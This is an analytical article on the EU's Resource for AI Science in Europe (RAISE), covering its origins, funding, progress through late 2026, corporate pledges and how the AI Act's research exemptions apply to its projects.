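# RAISE in European Union AI policy

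## What RAISE is and which EU strategies it serves

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is a virtual research institute of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, launched it as a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 to give scientists in Europe easier access to the large amounts of computing power, data, skilled people and money that AI research needs. "Virtual institute" is the Commission's term. In practice, RAISE has no building and consists of grants, research networks and access rights to computers owned by others, which a secretariat coordinates.

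Three European Commission policy papers explain where RAISE comes from. The broadest, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), dates from April. The *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), about the use of AI in industry and public services, followed on 8 October. The Commission sets up RAISE in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) (the AI in Science Strategy), published the same day.

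### Two aims and four resources

RAISE has two aims. The first, "Science for AI", is research on AI itself, to build more capable models and find ways around the weaknesses of current ones. The second, "AI in science", is the use of AI as a tool in other disciplines. The Commission's main example of this is AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction program whose creators won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

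The case for joining AI research with the sciences that use it is that each should help the other. For example, a chemistry problem that current models can't solve gives AI researchers something specific to fix, and chemists can then use the improved model. As evidence that this works, the European Commission cites Google DeepMind and AISSAI, a centre of the French research organisation CNRS, in a footnote. These are reasonable examples, but both organisations can employ chemists and machine-learning engineers themselves, while RAISE has to achieve the same effect with people who work for different universities in different countries.

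RAISE's four resources are computing power, data, talent and research funding, and they mostly belong to other organisations. The computing power comes from EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU, participating countries and private partners invest in supercomputers. Through EuroHPC's "AI for Science and for Collaborative EU Projects" access channel, selected EU-funded projects skip a second round of peer review and get priority over other requests. For data, RAISE relies on the European Open Science Cloud, a federation of research-data repositories, and on its own networks, whose members should identify, gather and clean the datasets their field lacks. The talent resource consists of doctoral training, fellowships and exchange schemes. The research funding comes mainly from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027.

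RAISE arranges access to these resources but owns none of them, so the Commission's preferred verb, "pools", slightly overstates its role. The combination of resources is still unusual. According to the Commission, comparable schemes elsewhere, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States, provide only data and computing.

### The planned parts

Most researchers would encounter RAISE through a network. A Thematic Network of Excellence brings together leading groups that use AI in one scientific discipline. The European Network of Frontier AI Labs does the same for labs that work on the capabilities of AI itself ("frontier" AI means the most advanced current models). Members should get fairly long-term funding, as well as computing time and datasets on a scale that the Commission argues only the EU can coordinate.

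The AI in Science Strategy describes a materials science network as an example. The network would bring together labs, some of them in industry, that already use AI to analyse, discover and test materials. They would align their research agendas and share data under the standards of the Materials Commons, a digital infrastructure for advanced materials research that the EU is setting up. They would turn the shared data into datasets ready for training and use these to train foundation models, which are large general models that other groups can adapt to their own tasks. Finally, in automated laboratories, a model would propose a compound, robots would make and measure it, and the measurements would feed into the next proposal. The Commission hopes this will lead to better batteries, solar cells, fuel cells and carbon-capture materials. It expects startups to take the results to market, possibly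 through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out new technology. Fellowships and exchanges would spread the network's know-how to other labs.

Materials science is a favourable example. The European Commission estimates that AI use there is growing by almost 50% a year, among the fastest rates of any field. It also reports that robot laboratories of this sort could identify and validate new materials more than 1,000 times faster than conventional techniques. That figure comes from one journal article and describes what could happen, so it's best not to rely on it. A network for the social sciences would have no robots to speed up the work and probably much messier data, and nobody has described what it would look like.

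The doctoral networks would train PhD students to use AI in their own discipline. They follow the model of the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, in which groups of institutions train PhD students together. The secretariat keeps the parts of RAISE in touch with one another. The Commission pays for it at first through a Coordination and Support Action, a Horizon Europe grant that covers organising work rather than research. RAISE also has a high-level academic advisory board. Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts* describes it as 10 to 15 leading academics who will give independent scientific advice.

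The Commission has not yet settled how RAISE will run in the long term. It wants a governance structure in which the EU countries, the private sector and both research communities have a voice, but it has put off the details until the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

### From "CERN for AI" to a network without a site

The idea for RAISE predates its name. Early in 2024, a group of scientists nominated by European academies at the Commission's request advised it to create an institute of this kind, ALLEA reported in *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science*. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. People began calling it a "CERN for AI".

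EURAXESS, in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), was still using the label for RAISE on the day the AI in Science Strategy came out, but it fits badly. Governments created CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, through a convention they signed in 1953. Its member states pay yearly contributions, and it owns its site and accelerators and employs its own staff. RAISE has no treaty and no machine of its own, and its pilot money comes from a research programme that ends in 2027. CADE, in *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, describes it as a distributed network, which is nearly the opposite of CERN. Physicists went to Geneva because no single country could afford the accelerator, while researchers in RAISE stay where they are.

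The idea of a "CERN for AI" seems to have split into two projects, with the shared machine going to the AI Gigafactories, a set of very large computing centres, and the scientific community going to RAISE. In the Action Plan, the European Commission named CERN as the inspiration for the Gigafactories, and only then added that RAISE "could pool resources" for scientists in the same spirit. The "CERN for AI" as people first imagined it would combine both projects, of which RAISE is much the cheaper.

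The Action Plan also linked the two names by presenting the European AI Research Council "in the form of" RAISE. It set 2026 as the date for a pilot. Six months later, in the October strategies, the Commission referred simply to RAISE and brought the launch forward to November 2025.

### What RAISE takes from each strategy

The Action Plan covers five fields: computing infrastructure, data, AI development and adoption, skills, and help with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. RAISE depends on the plan most for computing infrastructure and data.

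An AI Factory is a computing centre that has a EuroHPC supercomputer and offers services such as training and programming help. Startups, universities and public authorities can apply for computing time. When the Action Plan came out, EuroHPC had selected 13 AI Factories. A year later PubAffairs Bruxelles, in *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, counted 19, plus 13 "antennas", which give countries without such a supercomputer remote access to one elsewhere.

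Gigafactories are larger versions of the AI Factories. The best AI Factory machines have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. A Gigafactory would have more than 100,000, which the European Commission considers enough to train the next generation of frontier models. Public and private investors would jointly fund up to five Gigafactories, and the Commission planned to open the call in the last quarter of 2025. In November 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the plan had stalled. The delay directly affects RAISE because the AI in Science Strategy would reserve time for scientists in the Gigafactories. For now, RAISE researchers can use the AI Factories.

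Data Labs, which are part of the AI Factories, address the problem that useful data are scattered and stored in incompatible formats. A Data Lab is meant to bring together data from AI Factories that serve the same sector and connect them to the Common European Data Spaces, the EU's frameworks for sharing data within a sector such as health or energy. It could also clean datasets, convert them to standard formats and produce synthetic data. If this works, a team that wants to train a model on medical records from several countries would go to one place instead of many. RAISE's role is to tell the designers of these labs what scientists need.

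On skills, the Action Plan promises an AI Skills Academy with fellowships for PhD candidates from inside and outside the EU, a pilot degree in generative AI and an apprenticeship programme. It also includes a Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme to attract researchers to Europe with the prospect of a lasting job. The RAISE doctoral networks are a specialised addition to these measures.

The Apply AI Strategy aims to increase the use of AI in many sectors, including healthcare, robotics, manufacturing, defence and the public sector. Only 13.5% of EU businesses had adopted AI when the Commission wrote it. The Commission asks organisations to follow an "AI first policy", which means considering AI early whenever they have a problem to solve, while weighing its risks. About €1 billion from existing programmes supports the strategy.

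This strategy connects RAISE to the Apply AI Alliance and an AI Observatory. The Alliance is a forum where companies, researchers and civil-society groups talk to policy makers, and where RAISE laboratories might find firms willing to develop promising results. The Observatory will track AI's effects on each sector and on the labour market, and the Commission wants to add its figures on scientists' use of AI. Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025) gives the planned dates as the last quarter of 2025 for the Alliance and the second quarter of 2026 for the Observatory.

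The European Commission's launch press release, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), presented RAISE as a flagship of both October strategies and put the pilot's funding at €107 million. RAISE's two aims connect it to both strategies, though there may also be some double counting in claiming one modest project for the two. AI in science is the whole subject of the AI in Science Strategy. Science for AI matters to the Apply AI Strategy because the Commission doesn't want European industry to depend on foreign models. In that strategy, the Commission plans a Frontier AI Initiative, which brings companies and academics together to build advanced models and includes competitions whose winners get free time on EuroHPC supercomputers. A group of leading European AI labs, assembled through RAISE, is to contribute to that initiative. Two members of the Commission, Henna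 Virkkunen for technology and Ekaterina Zaharieva for research, launched RAISE together in Copenhagen, and their portfolios roughly match the division between the two strategies.

All three papers are communications, which the Commission uses to tell the other EU institutions what it intends to do. Unlike regulations, directives and decisions, communications aren't legally binding under the EU treaties. A researcher can't go to court over the computing time that the AI in Science Strategy offers, and a government can ignore the request to align its research agenda without breaking any rule. The binding texts are the Horizon Europe regulation, the grant agreements that successful applicants sign, and the AI Act.

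### What exists in December 2026

The AI in Science Strategy ends with a list of actions, most of them with dates, so readers can check the Commission's progress.

It launched the pilot on time, but the first coordination project, SCIANCE, due in the same quarter, started slightly late. SCIANCE had only just passed its evaluation when Zaharieva named it in Copenhagen, and according to Euro-BioImaging, the consortium was then about to prepare its grant agreement. Work began on 13 January 2026, according to *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) from the European Science Foundation (ESF), which coordinates the project. The partners cover five pilot areas: fundamental physics and astronomy, materials science, life science, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. They are to work out what each area needs from AI and turn that into a research agenda, along with a roadmap for upgrading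 infrastructure.

For now, SCIANCE also makes up most of RAISE as an organisation. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it is piloting the RAISE Secretariat, a Digital Hub and a training branch called the RAISE Academy. ISTI-CNR's *SCIANCE* gives the project's length as 30 months, so it should run until about mid-2028, a few months into the next EU budget.

The RAISE Hub, a website, opened on 15 October 2026 at the second AI in Science Summit in Dublin. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *AI in Science Summit 2026 (AIS26)* describes the summit as the yearly conference that drives the strategy forward. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) presents the Hub as a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise for AI in science. It includes a registry of good practices. One entry covers Galaxy, an open-source data analysis platform that lets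 researchers from any discipline run ready-made AI models for image analysis without computing resources of their own. Chiang Jurado (2026) announced the entry's acceptance in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*. The service sounds useful, but the Hub's contribution is to make it better known. Chiang Jurado adds that RAISE is at this stage "strongly focused on bottom-up engagement", meaning that it is still asking researchers what they want.

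The same launch introduced a RAISE Forum, for discussion among researchers, and a RAISE Observatory. The observatory is separate from the AI Observatory of the Apply AI Strategy and covers a narrower subject. In *SCIANCE project kicks off*, OpenAIRE says its role in SCIANCE is to build an observatory that maps how scientists use AI, what infrastructure they use for it, and the new directions they are taking it in. The evidence comes from the OpenAIRE Graph, an open database of research outputs and the links between them.

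The clearest delay is in setting up the advisory board. The Commission had planned to do this by the end of 2025, but it opened the call for members on 15 June 2026 and closed it on 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The board is therefore at least eight months late, and no appointments seem to have been announced so far. The Commission also chose the first pilot calls, and SCIANCE started asking the disciplines for their priorities, before the board meant to give RAISE scientific guidance had any members.

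The list dates the funding of both the Thematic Networks of Excellence and the doctoral networks to the last quarter of 2025, but the calls for them belong to the Horizon Europe programme for 2026 and 2027. The date can only refer to the decision to spend the money. The networks start work much later, because they must first apply, pass evaluation and sign a grant agreement. The list gives the same date for reserved time in the Gigafactories, but that plan has stalled, so there is no time to reserve yet. When RAISE began, Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reported worries about its scale, speed and flexibility. The worries about speed have proved about half right. The conferences, the website and the coordination came roughly when the Commission said they would, but the parts that need a large machine or a panel of eminent people did not.

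Other entries are on schedule or not due yet. The campaign for company pledges, planned for 2026, opened at the Dublin summit, as The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported. A hub to evaluate scientific AI models is due in 2027, and the Commission has promised a report on the whole strategy by the end of that year. The partnership with EU countries and companies that would make RAISE permanent is due last, in 2028.

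## Competitiveness, funding and the European Research Area

The Commission justifies RAISE mainly on economic grounds. It argues that Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI because its computers, data and researchers are scattered. Pooling them should create "critical mass", meaning enough people and equipment working on the same problems to compete with the best. The resulting research should lead to European products. The Commission has much better evidence that Europe is behind than that RAISE would fix this.

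### Is fragmentation the reason Europe lags?

Few dispute that the EU trails the US and China in AI. In its AI in Science Strategy, the European Commission puts the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the US and 15% for China. The EU has 6% of the world's "AI players", roughly the organisations active in the field, and 3% of AI patents. Until 2017 European researchers published more papers that apply AI than anyone else, but China and the US have since overtaken them.

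The Commission's diagnosis draws on three reports from 2024. In *The future of European competitiveness*, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe has strong research but splits its public spending among poorly coordinated national programmes. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, proposed in *Much more than a market* that research and knowledge should move across EU borders as freely as goods, services, people and capital. Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, led an expert group that reviewed Horizon Europe in *Align, act, accelerate*. The Commission took from Heitor's report the idea of tracking how scientists take up AI, so that it can adjust its policy over time.

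These reports make a reasonable case that Europe wastes money by dividing it, but the AI figures don't show that this is why Europe trails. Europe had just as many separate research systems in 2017, when it was ahead. Taking part has since become more expensive, because large models need computing power that few public bodies can afford. The Commission quotes a Stanford University institute's judgment that no university in the world can build a frontier AI system on a par with industry. American universities therefore have much the same problem as European ones, but the US has richer companies. At the launch, Semafor's *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* described Europe's public programmes as a substitute for what private firms invest in the US and China. If that's right, Europe mostly lacks private capital, and better coordination of public money would fix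 only part of the problem.

The best reply is the *RAISE the bar submission* from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. It argues that frontier AI research benefits from concentrated computing and talent, and that fragmentation drives researchers trained in Europe to hubs such as Silicon Valley, London and Beijing. Fragmentation may have done little harm until a good paper needed thousands of processors rather than a few, which would explain why Europe lost its lead when it did. The argument for concentration is also awkward for RAISE, which leaves researchers and computers where they are.

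### What the Commission can pool

The Commission again cites AlphaFold, which two million researchers use, as evidence that pooling works. It credits the program's success partly to high-quality experimental data from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). This is good evidence for pooling data but weaker evidence for a distributed institute, since a single company, Google DeepMind, used the data to build AlphaFold and had plenty of computing power of its own.

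A closer precedent is the nine Networks of Excellence, which connect AI laboratories in different countries. The Commission has already spent over €100 million on them, about as much as the whole RAISE pilot will cost. The strategy describes the networks' purpose but not their results, which would be the most direct test of the RAISE approach.

The Commission controls little of what it wants to pool, since about 90% of public research funding in the EU comes from national budgets. To influence how that money is spent, it relies on the European Research Area (ERA), the framework in which EU countries and the Commission coordinate research policy. The ERA's current work programme is the ERA Policy Agenda for 2025 to 2027, which the Council, where national ministers meet, adopted as a recommendation. The agenda includes an ERA Action on AI in science, through which the Commission works with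 national governments and research organisations. Gomez, in *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science*, dates this action to 23 May 2025, the day the ministers adopted conclusions calling for a common European approach.

Neither a Council recommendation nor Council conclusions can oblige a government to spend anything. The Commission can attach conditions to its own grants, such as rules on sharing data, and it can decide which EU-funded projects get priority on EuroHPC machines. It can't tell the German or Polish research ministry to fund materials science through a RAISE network. It writes only that the Commission and the EU countries "could seek to align" their funding agendas. In a footnote, it adds that this would respect Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which EU research policy must not prevent countries from running their own.

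The Commission also wants to link RAISE and the ERA to the AI Board, the group of national representatives that the AI Act set up to help apply the law consistently. The Board will stay informed about the ERA's work on AI, and countries' representation in RAISE should connect directly to the Board. This is sensible because the officials who handle AI regulation and those who fund research often work in different ministries. But the Board has no research budget, so the link improves communication without increasing funding.

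An ERA Act could change the balance somewhat. The EU treaties allow legislation to implement the research area, and the Commission wants the act to bring national and EU research priorities closer together and to push countries towards the old target of spending 3% of GDP on research. In the AI in Science Strategy, the Commission described the act as "forthcoming" and promised only that coordination on AI would aim to fit with it. Even a strong act would have to respect Article 4(3), so it seems unlikely to put national research budgets at RAISE's disposal.

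Even when coordination is voluntary, governments sometimes build on EU schemes if the EU pays enough of the cost, as they did with EuroHPC's supercomputers. How much they will align with RAISE probably depends on what it offers them.

### The money

The sums that people associate with RAISE differ enormously in size, and only the smaller ones pay for RAISE itself.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
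| First coordination grant | €3 million | SCIANCE, which is piloting the secretariat |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Calls for research and training projects under Horizon Europe's 2026–27 programme |
| Access to Gigafactories | Up to €600 million | Reserved computing time for scientists and startups |
| Horizon Europe spending on AI in 2025 | About €1.6 billion | All AI research, including about €0.7 billion for AI in science |
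| Aim for 2028 | Over €3 billion a year | The same, doubled |

The pilot's budget is €108 million in the strategy and €107 million in the launch announcement, a difference that looks like rounding. Science|Business (2025) reported planned calls of €30 million for scientific foundation models, €28 million for networks of excellence, €30 million for doctoral training and €32 million for laboratory automation. These add up to €120 million, which is €13 million more than the figure in the launch announcement and harder to explain.

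The official figure for the excellence and doctoral networks together also rose within a month, from €58 million in October 2025 (ERA Portal Austria, 2025) to €75 million at the November launch (EUbusiness, *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). The earlier figure matches the sum of the €28 million and €30 million reported in the press. Adding the €32 million for laboratory automation to the later one gives exactly €107 million, the pilot's official budget. If this isn't a coincidence, the call for foundation models sits outside that budget. All of these figures were plans, as the work programme for 2026 and 2027, which sets the actual amounts, had not yet come out.

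The pilot is small however the Commission counts it, at about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's €93.5 billion. The EU gives more money to scientists who use AI through the European Research Council, which funds projects that researchers propose themselves and awarded around €450 million for AI in science in 2023 alone.

The €600 million, more than five times the size of the pilot, would come from Horizon Europe and pay for access to hardware. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* describes this as dedicated time in the Gigafactories. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), the EU opened the call to build them in July 2026, for up to seven sites, up from the five first planned. If computing time is roughly proportional to money, €600 million would buy scientists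 and startups about 2% of the computing time from a €30 billion investment. That could still be a lot by academic standards, but only if the stalled plan goes ahead.

The Commission promised to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to over €3 billion, with 2028 as the target year. Horizon Europe invested €6.4 billion in AI from 2021 to 2024, an average of €1.6 billion a year, and another €1.6 billion in 2025, so spending was flat when the Commission made this promise. Because 2028 falls in the next EU budget, the doubling depended on money the Commission did not yet have.

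In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe from 2028 to 2034, nearly twice the current programme. Heitor's group had recommended €220 billion. Under the Commission's proposal, AI spending could double while taking up about the same share of the programme, but if governments cut the budget, doubling it would require a larger share, at the expense of other research. The Commission can't settle RAISE's future funding by itself, because national governments must agree unanimously on the EU's long-term budget and the European Parliament must consent to it.

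### Is it enough, and will it come in time?

At the Copenhagen launch, Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist and co-author of the annual State of AI report, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI are "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Benaich invests in AI companies and was speaking off the cuff, but American spending on AI for science suggests that the lower end of his range is about right. By October 2026, companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium around the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about 20 times the budget of the RAISE pilot, before counting any American public money. The comparison overstates US spending a little, because companies set their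 own price on credits that cost them less to provide.

The American programme also undermines an argument the Commission made at the launch. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in its research department, told the Copenhagen conference that the US and China were strong in AI but had no strategy or dedicated actions for AI in science. Her claim was already doubtful, since the strategy published a month earlier lists both countries among those with national initiatives in the field.

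Slow funding is also a problem. Science|Business warned that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, who runs the Digital Research Centre Denmark, said the money should have been available the next day. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, published on 30 November 2026, an EU envoy gave Europe a deadline that would expire between late 2027 and mid-2028. Such deadlines are partly rhetorical, and missing this one wouldn't mean Europe had lost AI for good. But if the envoy is roughly right, some RAISE projects may start too late to help as intended.

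Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at EMBL, pointed out that Horizon Europe projects running in late 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT came out, and that their rules left researchers little room to change course. This seems a more serious criticism than the delay alone, because AI has moved so quickly that a three-year plan written in 2026 may describe a method that is outdated by 2028. Zaharieva has accepted the point and wants to let scientists change direction mid-project.

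The third complaint was that RAISE is vague. Benaich attended three sessions about it and said, "I still have no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". He agreed that Europe needs closer coordination, but noted that some fields lack data and others lack computing power or people. The Commission could answer that these differences are a reason to begin with a pilot and ask each field what it needs, as SCIANCE is doing. That is reasonable for a first phase, but it means the Commission announced an institute before working out what it would do for most disciplines.

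University associations were more supportive. Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities called the plan "quite visionary", and Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities also supported it. Deketelaere asked for "timely and sustained" funding, and Palmowski for a much larger budget once the pilot ends. The associations' members would receive a good part of that money, so their support is weaker evidence about the plan's design than the criticism is.

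Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, replied that Europe should prepare for the next kind of AI instead of chasing the current one. The proposed Horizon Europe programme for 2028 to 2034 includes a "moonshot", a large project with a single ambitious goal, on AI that goes beyond large language models and draws more on physics and other sciences. A small budget is better suited to exploring new ideas than to competing to train the biggest model. But American and Chinese laboratories are also looking for the next approach, and can test more candidates at scale.

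### From results to European products

The Commission supports the last step of its argument mostly with examples. It mentions a French biotechnology company with a foundation model for biology, an Italian startup that uses satellite data to measure climate risk, and a Polish one that plans the synthesis of chemicals. It also reports that the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, an EU body that supports entrepreneurs, has about 800 AI startups in its network, worth close to €20 billion in total, or around €25 million each on average. Europe can clearly start such companies, but the figures don't show that they grow large or that a research network would help them do so.

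According to the Commission, startups that use AI in science face a single market that is still incomplete, especially for capital, as well as cautious investors, regulatory hurdles and a shortage of specialists. RAISE could ease the shortage by training people. It has largely no control over the other obstacles, though the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for early-stage technology, invested more than €150 million in AI projects in 2024. The Commission has also promised to examine how the AI Act's research exemption applies to spin-offs. Euronews' *The EU wants firms to get faster access to cutting-edge innovation* (2026) shows that the EU was still trying to bring research from laboratories to companies faster in July 2026.

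AlphaFold again illustrates the problem, since European public research supplied the data but an American-owned company built the product. The same could happen to RAISE's results, because the Commission wants all scientists to be able to build on discoveries made with RAISE's help. Open results are good for science, and startups in Europe can use them cheaply, but so can Google, which has more money and computing power to turn them into a service. The strategy calls for vigilance against unwanted technology transfer, but a network can't publish its best datasets and also reserve them for European firms. To benefit more than its rivals from open science, Europe needs companies that can develop products at least as fast, and RAISE doesn't supply the capital for that.

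The Commission proposes to measure RAISE's success with indicators covering publications, scientific foundation models, datasets, skills and companies. Only the company indicators would provide much evidence about products, and even if the number of startups rose, that wouldn't show that RAISE was the cause.

### Company pledges and technological sovereignty

The pledge campaign that opened at the Dublin summit might make up for part of any shortfall in public funding. The first contributors are the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind, according to a Brussels Times report on the Commission's announcement. They can offer money, computing time, AI models, software licences, data or training. In their pledges, organisations must show sustained support for AI in science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review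 progress every year.

That condition may be hard to enforce. The scientific publisher Elsevier, for example, announced its contribution in *Elsevier Commits to Accelerate AI-Driven Science Across Europe* (2026). Elsevier sells access to research papers, and the Commission is gathering evidence on whether scientists need better rights to reuse publications from publicly funded research. Elsevier's help may well be useful, but the company has a commercial interest in how scientists use AI with research papers.

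Google will give up to 200 researchers direct access to its frontier models and $3 million in computing credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026). If all 200 places are filled, that is $15,000 each, which is not enough to train a large model. The access is probably worth more than the credits. It covers AlphaFold 3, the weather model WeatherNext and AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. Folha de S.Paulo's *Google diz que liberará a grupo de pesquisadores o acesso a modelos* (2026) noted that experts had complained that only researchers in the US could get such access. By contrast, Nvidia had promised American science $1 billion over five years a week before the summit, according to Constantin's *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (2026).

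These pledges are in tension with the strategy's aim of "technological sovereignty", meaning Europe's ability to develop and use AI without depending on foreign suppliers. In the strategy, the Commission warns that researchers who lack public computing power turn to private providers and become over-dependent on proprietary models from private and foreign companies. Google's offer could encourage this dependence. According to APA's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026), the Commission will choose the 200 from among researchers whom RAISE funds. RAISE, a public programme for European independence, would then be steering its grant holders towards an American company's cloud.

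There is still a good case for accepting these pledges. Scientists need tools now, and refusing AlphaFold 3 would slow European biology without creating a European rival. Europe's public supercomputers already depend heavily on American processors, so complete independence isn't an option. The risk also varies with the type of pledge. A researcher who receives a dataset or a downloadable model can keep using it when the pledge ends, while one who builds an experiment around a model in Google's cloud must then pay or start again. The Commission could reduce lock-in by asking contributors to let researchers take their data and trained models elsewhere. The conditions reported from Dublin cover why and for how long a company helps, but don't include this.

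The French company Mistral offers a more European route, since it publishes the weights (the trained numbers needed to run a copy) of many of its models. In Dublin, Mistral and CERN announced a partnership to build what CERN calls a Large Physics Model. Physicists now use a long chain of specialised algorithms to identify particles from detector signals. The partners want to train one model on billions of simulated proton collisions to learn the whole chain. The model could also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. CERN wants it partly because an upgrade to its main accelerator should increase the number of collisions tenfold from around 2030.

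The Commission presented the partnership between CERN and Mistral as part of its pledge scheme, but CERN's announcement doesn't mention RAISE. CERN already had the data and Mistral had experience training large models, so they might well have worked together without RAISE. So far they have signed only a statement of intent, and Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reported that they disclosed neither a budget nor a timeline.

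## Which RAISE research the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has no specific exemption for RAISE. The Commission created RAISE through a communication, which can't override a regulation such as the AI Act, so RAISE researchers rely on the same two exemptions as every other scientist or developer.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI for sensitive uses such as education, hiring and policing. A system's provider is whoever develops it and places it on the market or puts it into service. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data, keep detailed documentation and make the system accurate and secure. Some other systems, including chatbots, carry only transparency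 duties. General-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, have separate rules. The act imposes almost no duties on the remaining AI, which probably includes most scientific models. Fines can reach €35 million for banned practices and €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) points out that universities can receive these fines as well as companies.

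### The two exemptions

The scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6) of the act covers AI systems and models, along with their output, on three conditions. The system must have been developed specifically for scientific research and development, so an ordinary product doesn't become exempt when a scientist uses it. It must also have been put into service, which means supplying it for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or starting to use it oneself, in the EU and for its intended purpose. Finally, scientific research and development must be its sole purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article's current text.

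The pre-market exemption, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The exemption applies whatever the developer's aims, so a company can rely on it while building a product. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which is a temporary trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

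The two exemptions differ mainly in when they end. A purely scientific system stays exempt under Article 2(6) for as long as researchers use it. Article 2(8) allows commercial aims, but its exemption ends when the system is first released or put to real use. It also covers only research on AI itself. A battery company that uses a finished materials model to look for better electrolytes is doing research with AI, so Article 2(8) doesn't cover that work.

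Recital 25, part of the act's non-binding preamble, supports this reading. It distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the AI reaches the market or enters service. Any other AI system used for research remains subject to the act. Under the recital, all research should also follow recognised ethical standards.

### How the exemptions apply to typical projects

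If a RAISE network develops a materials model that only its members use, Article 2(6) exempts the model as long as research is its sole purpose. Wernick and Meding accept that the exemption covers both in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator. However, the planned materials network includes industrial labs. If one of them uses the model to develop a product, research may no longer be the sole purpose. The act doesn't define "scientific research and development", so it's unclear whether the exemption covers industrial materials research.

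If the network then publishes the model and manufacturers start using it, the exemption may depend on whether publication counts as placing the model on the market. Placing it on the market would end the protection of Article 2(8), and Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. Publication counts only if it is part of a "commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, this depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count, but a non-profit organisation can still engage in commercial activity. A RAISE network that regularly releases models and has companies among its members is therefore more likely to meet the definition than a PhD student who uploads one model. This is interpretation rather than settled law.

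The answer matters little for most materials models, because predicting the properties of a crystal isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses. Article 2(12) also exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. A scientific foundation model isn't automatically a general-purpose model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives AlphaFold as an example of one that isn't. A network that released a general-purpose model would probably have to follow the act's rules for such models, which are lighter for open-source models unless they pose systemic risks.

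A university spin-off that sells the materials model places it on the market, so Article 2(8) no longer applies. If its customers are manufacturers, Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, because research isn't the sole purpose. It is less clear whether Article 2(6) covers a spin-off that sells only to research laboratories. Its system could still be purely scientific, and supplying it directly to a user counts as putting it into service, so there is a reasonable argument that the exemption applies. But the sale also places the system on the market, which Wernick and Meding think the exemption doesn't cover.

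The exemptions matter much more for a diagnostic tool that doctors try on patients. Developing the tool on stored scans is exempt under Article 2(8), but trying it in a hospital is testing in real-world conditions, which that article excludes from the exemption. Article 2(6) has no such exclusion, so the team could argue that the trial is exempt because it is purely scientific, but this argument is weak if the team hopes to get the tool approved as a medical device.

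Without an exemption, the team can still test the tool if it follows the act's conditions, which include drawing up a real-world testing plan. Outside regulatory sandboxes, the act used to allow such testing only for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 to allow it for products such as medical devices as well. The team must also follow medical-device law.

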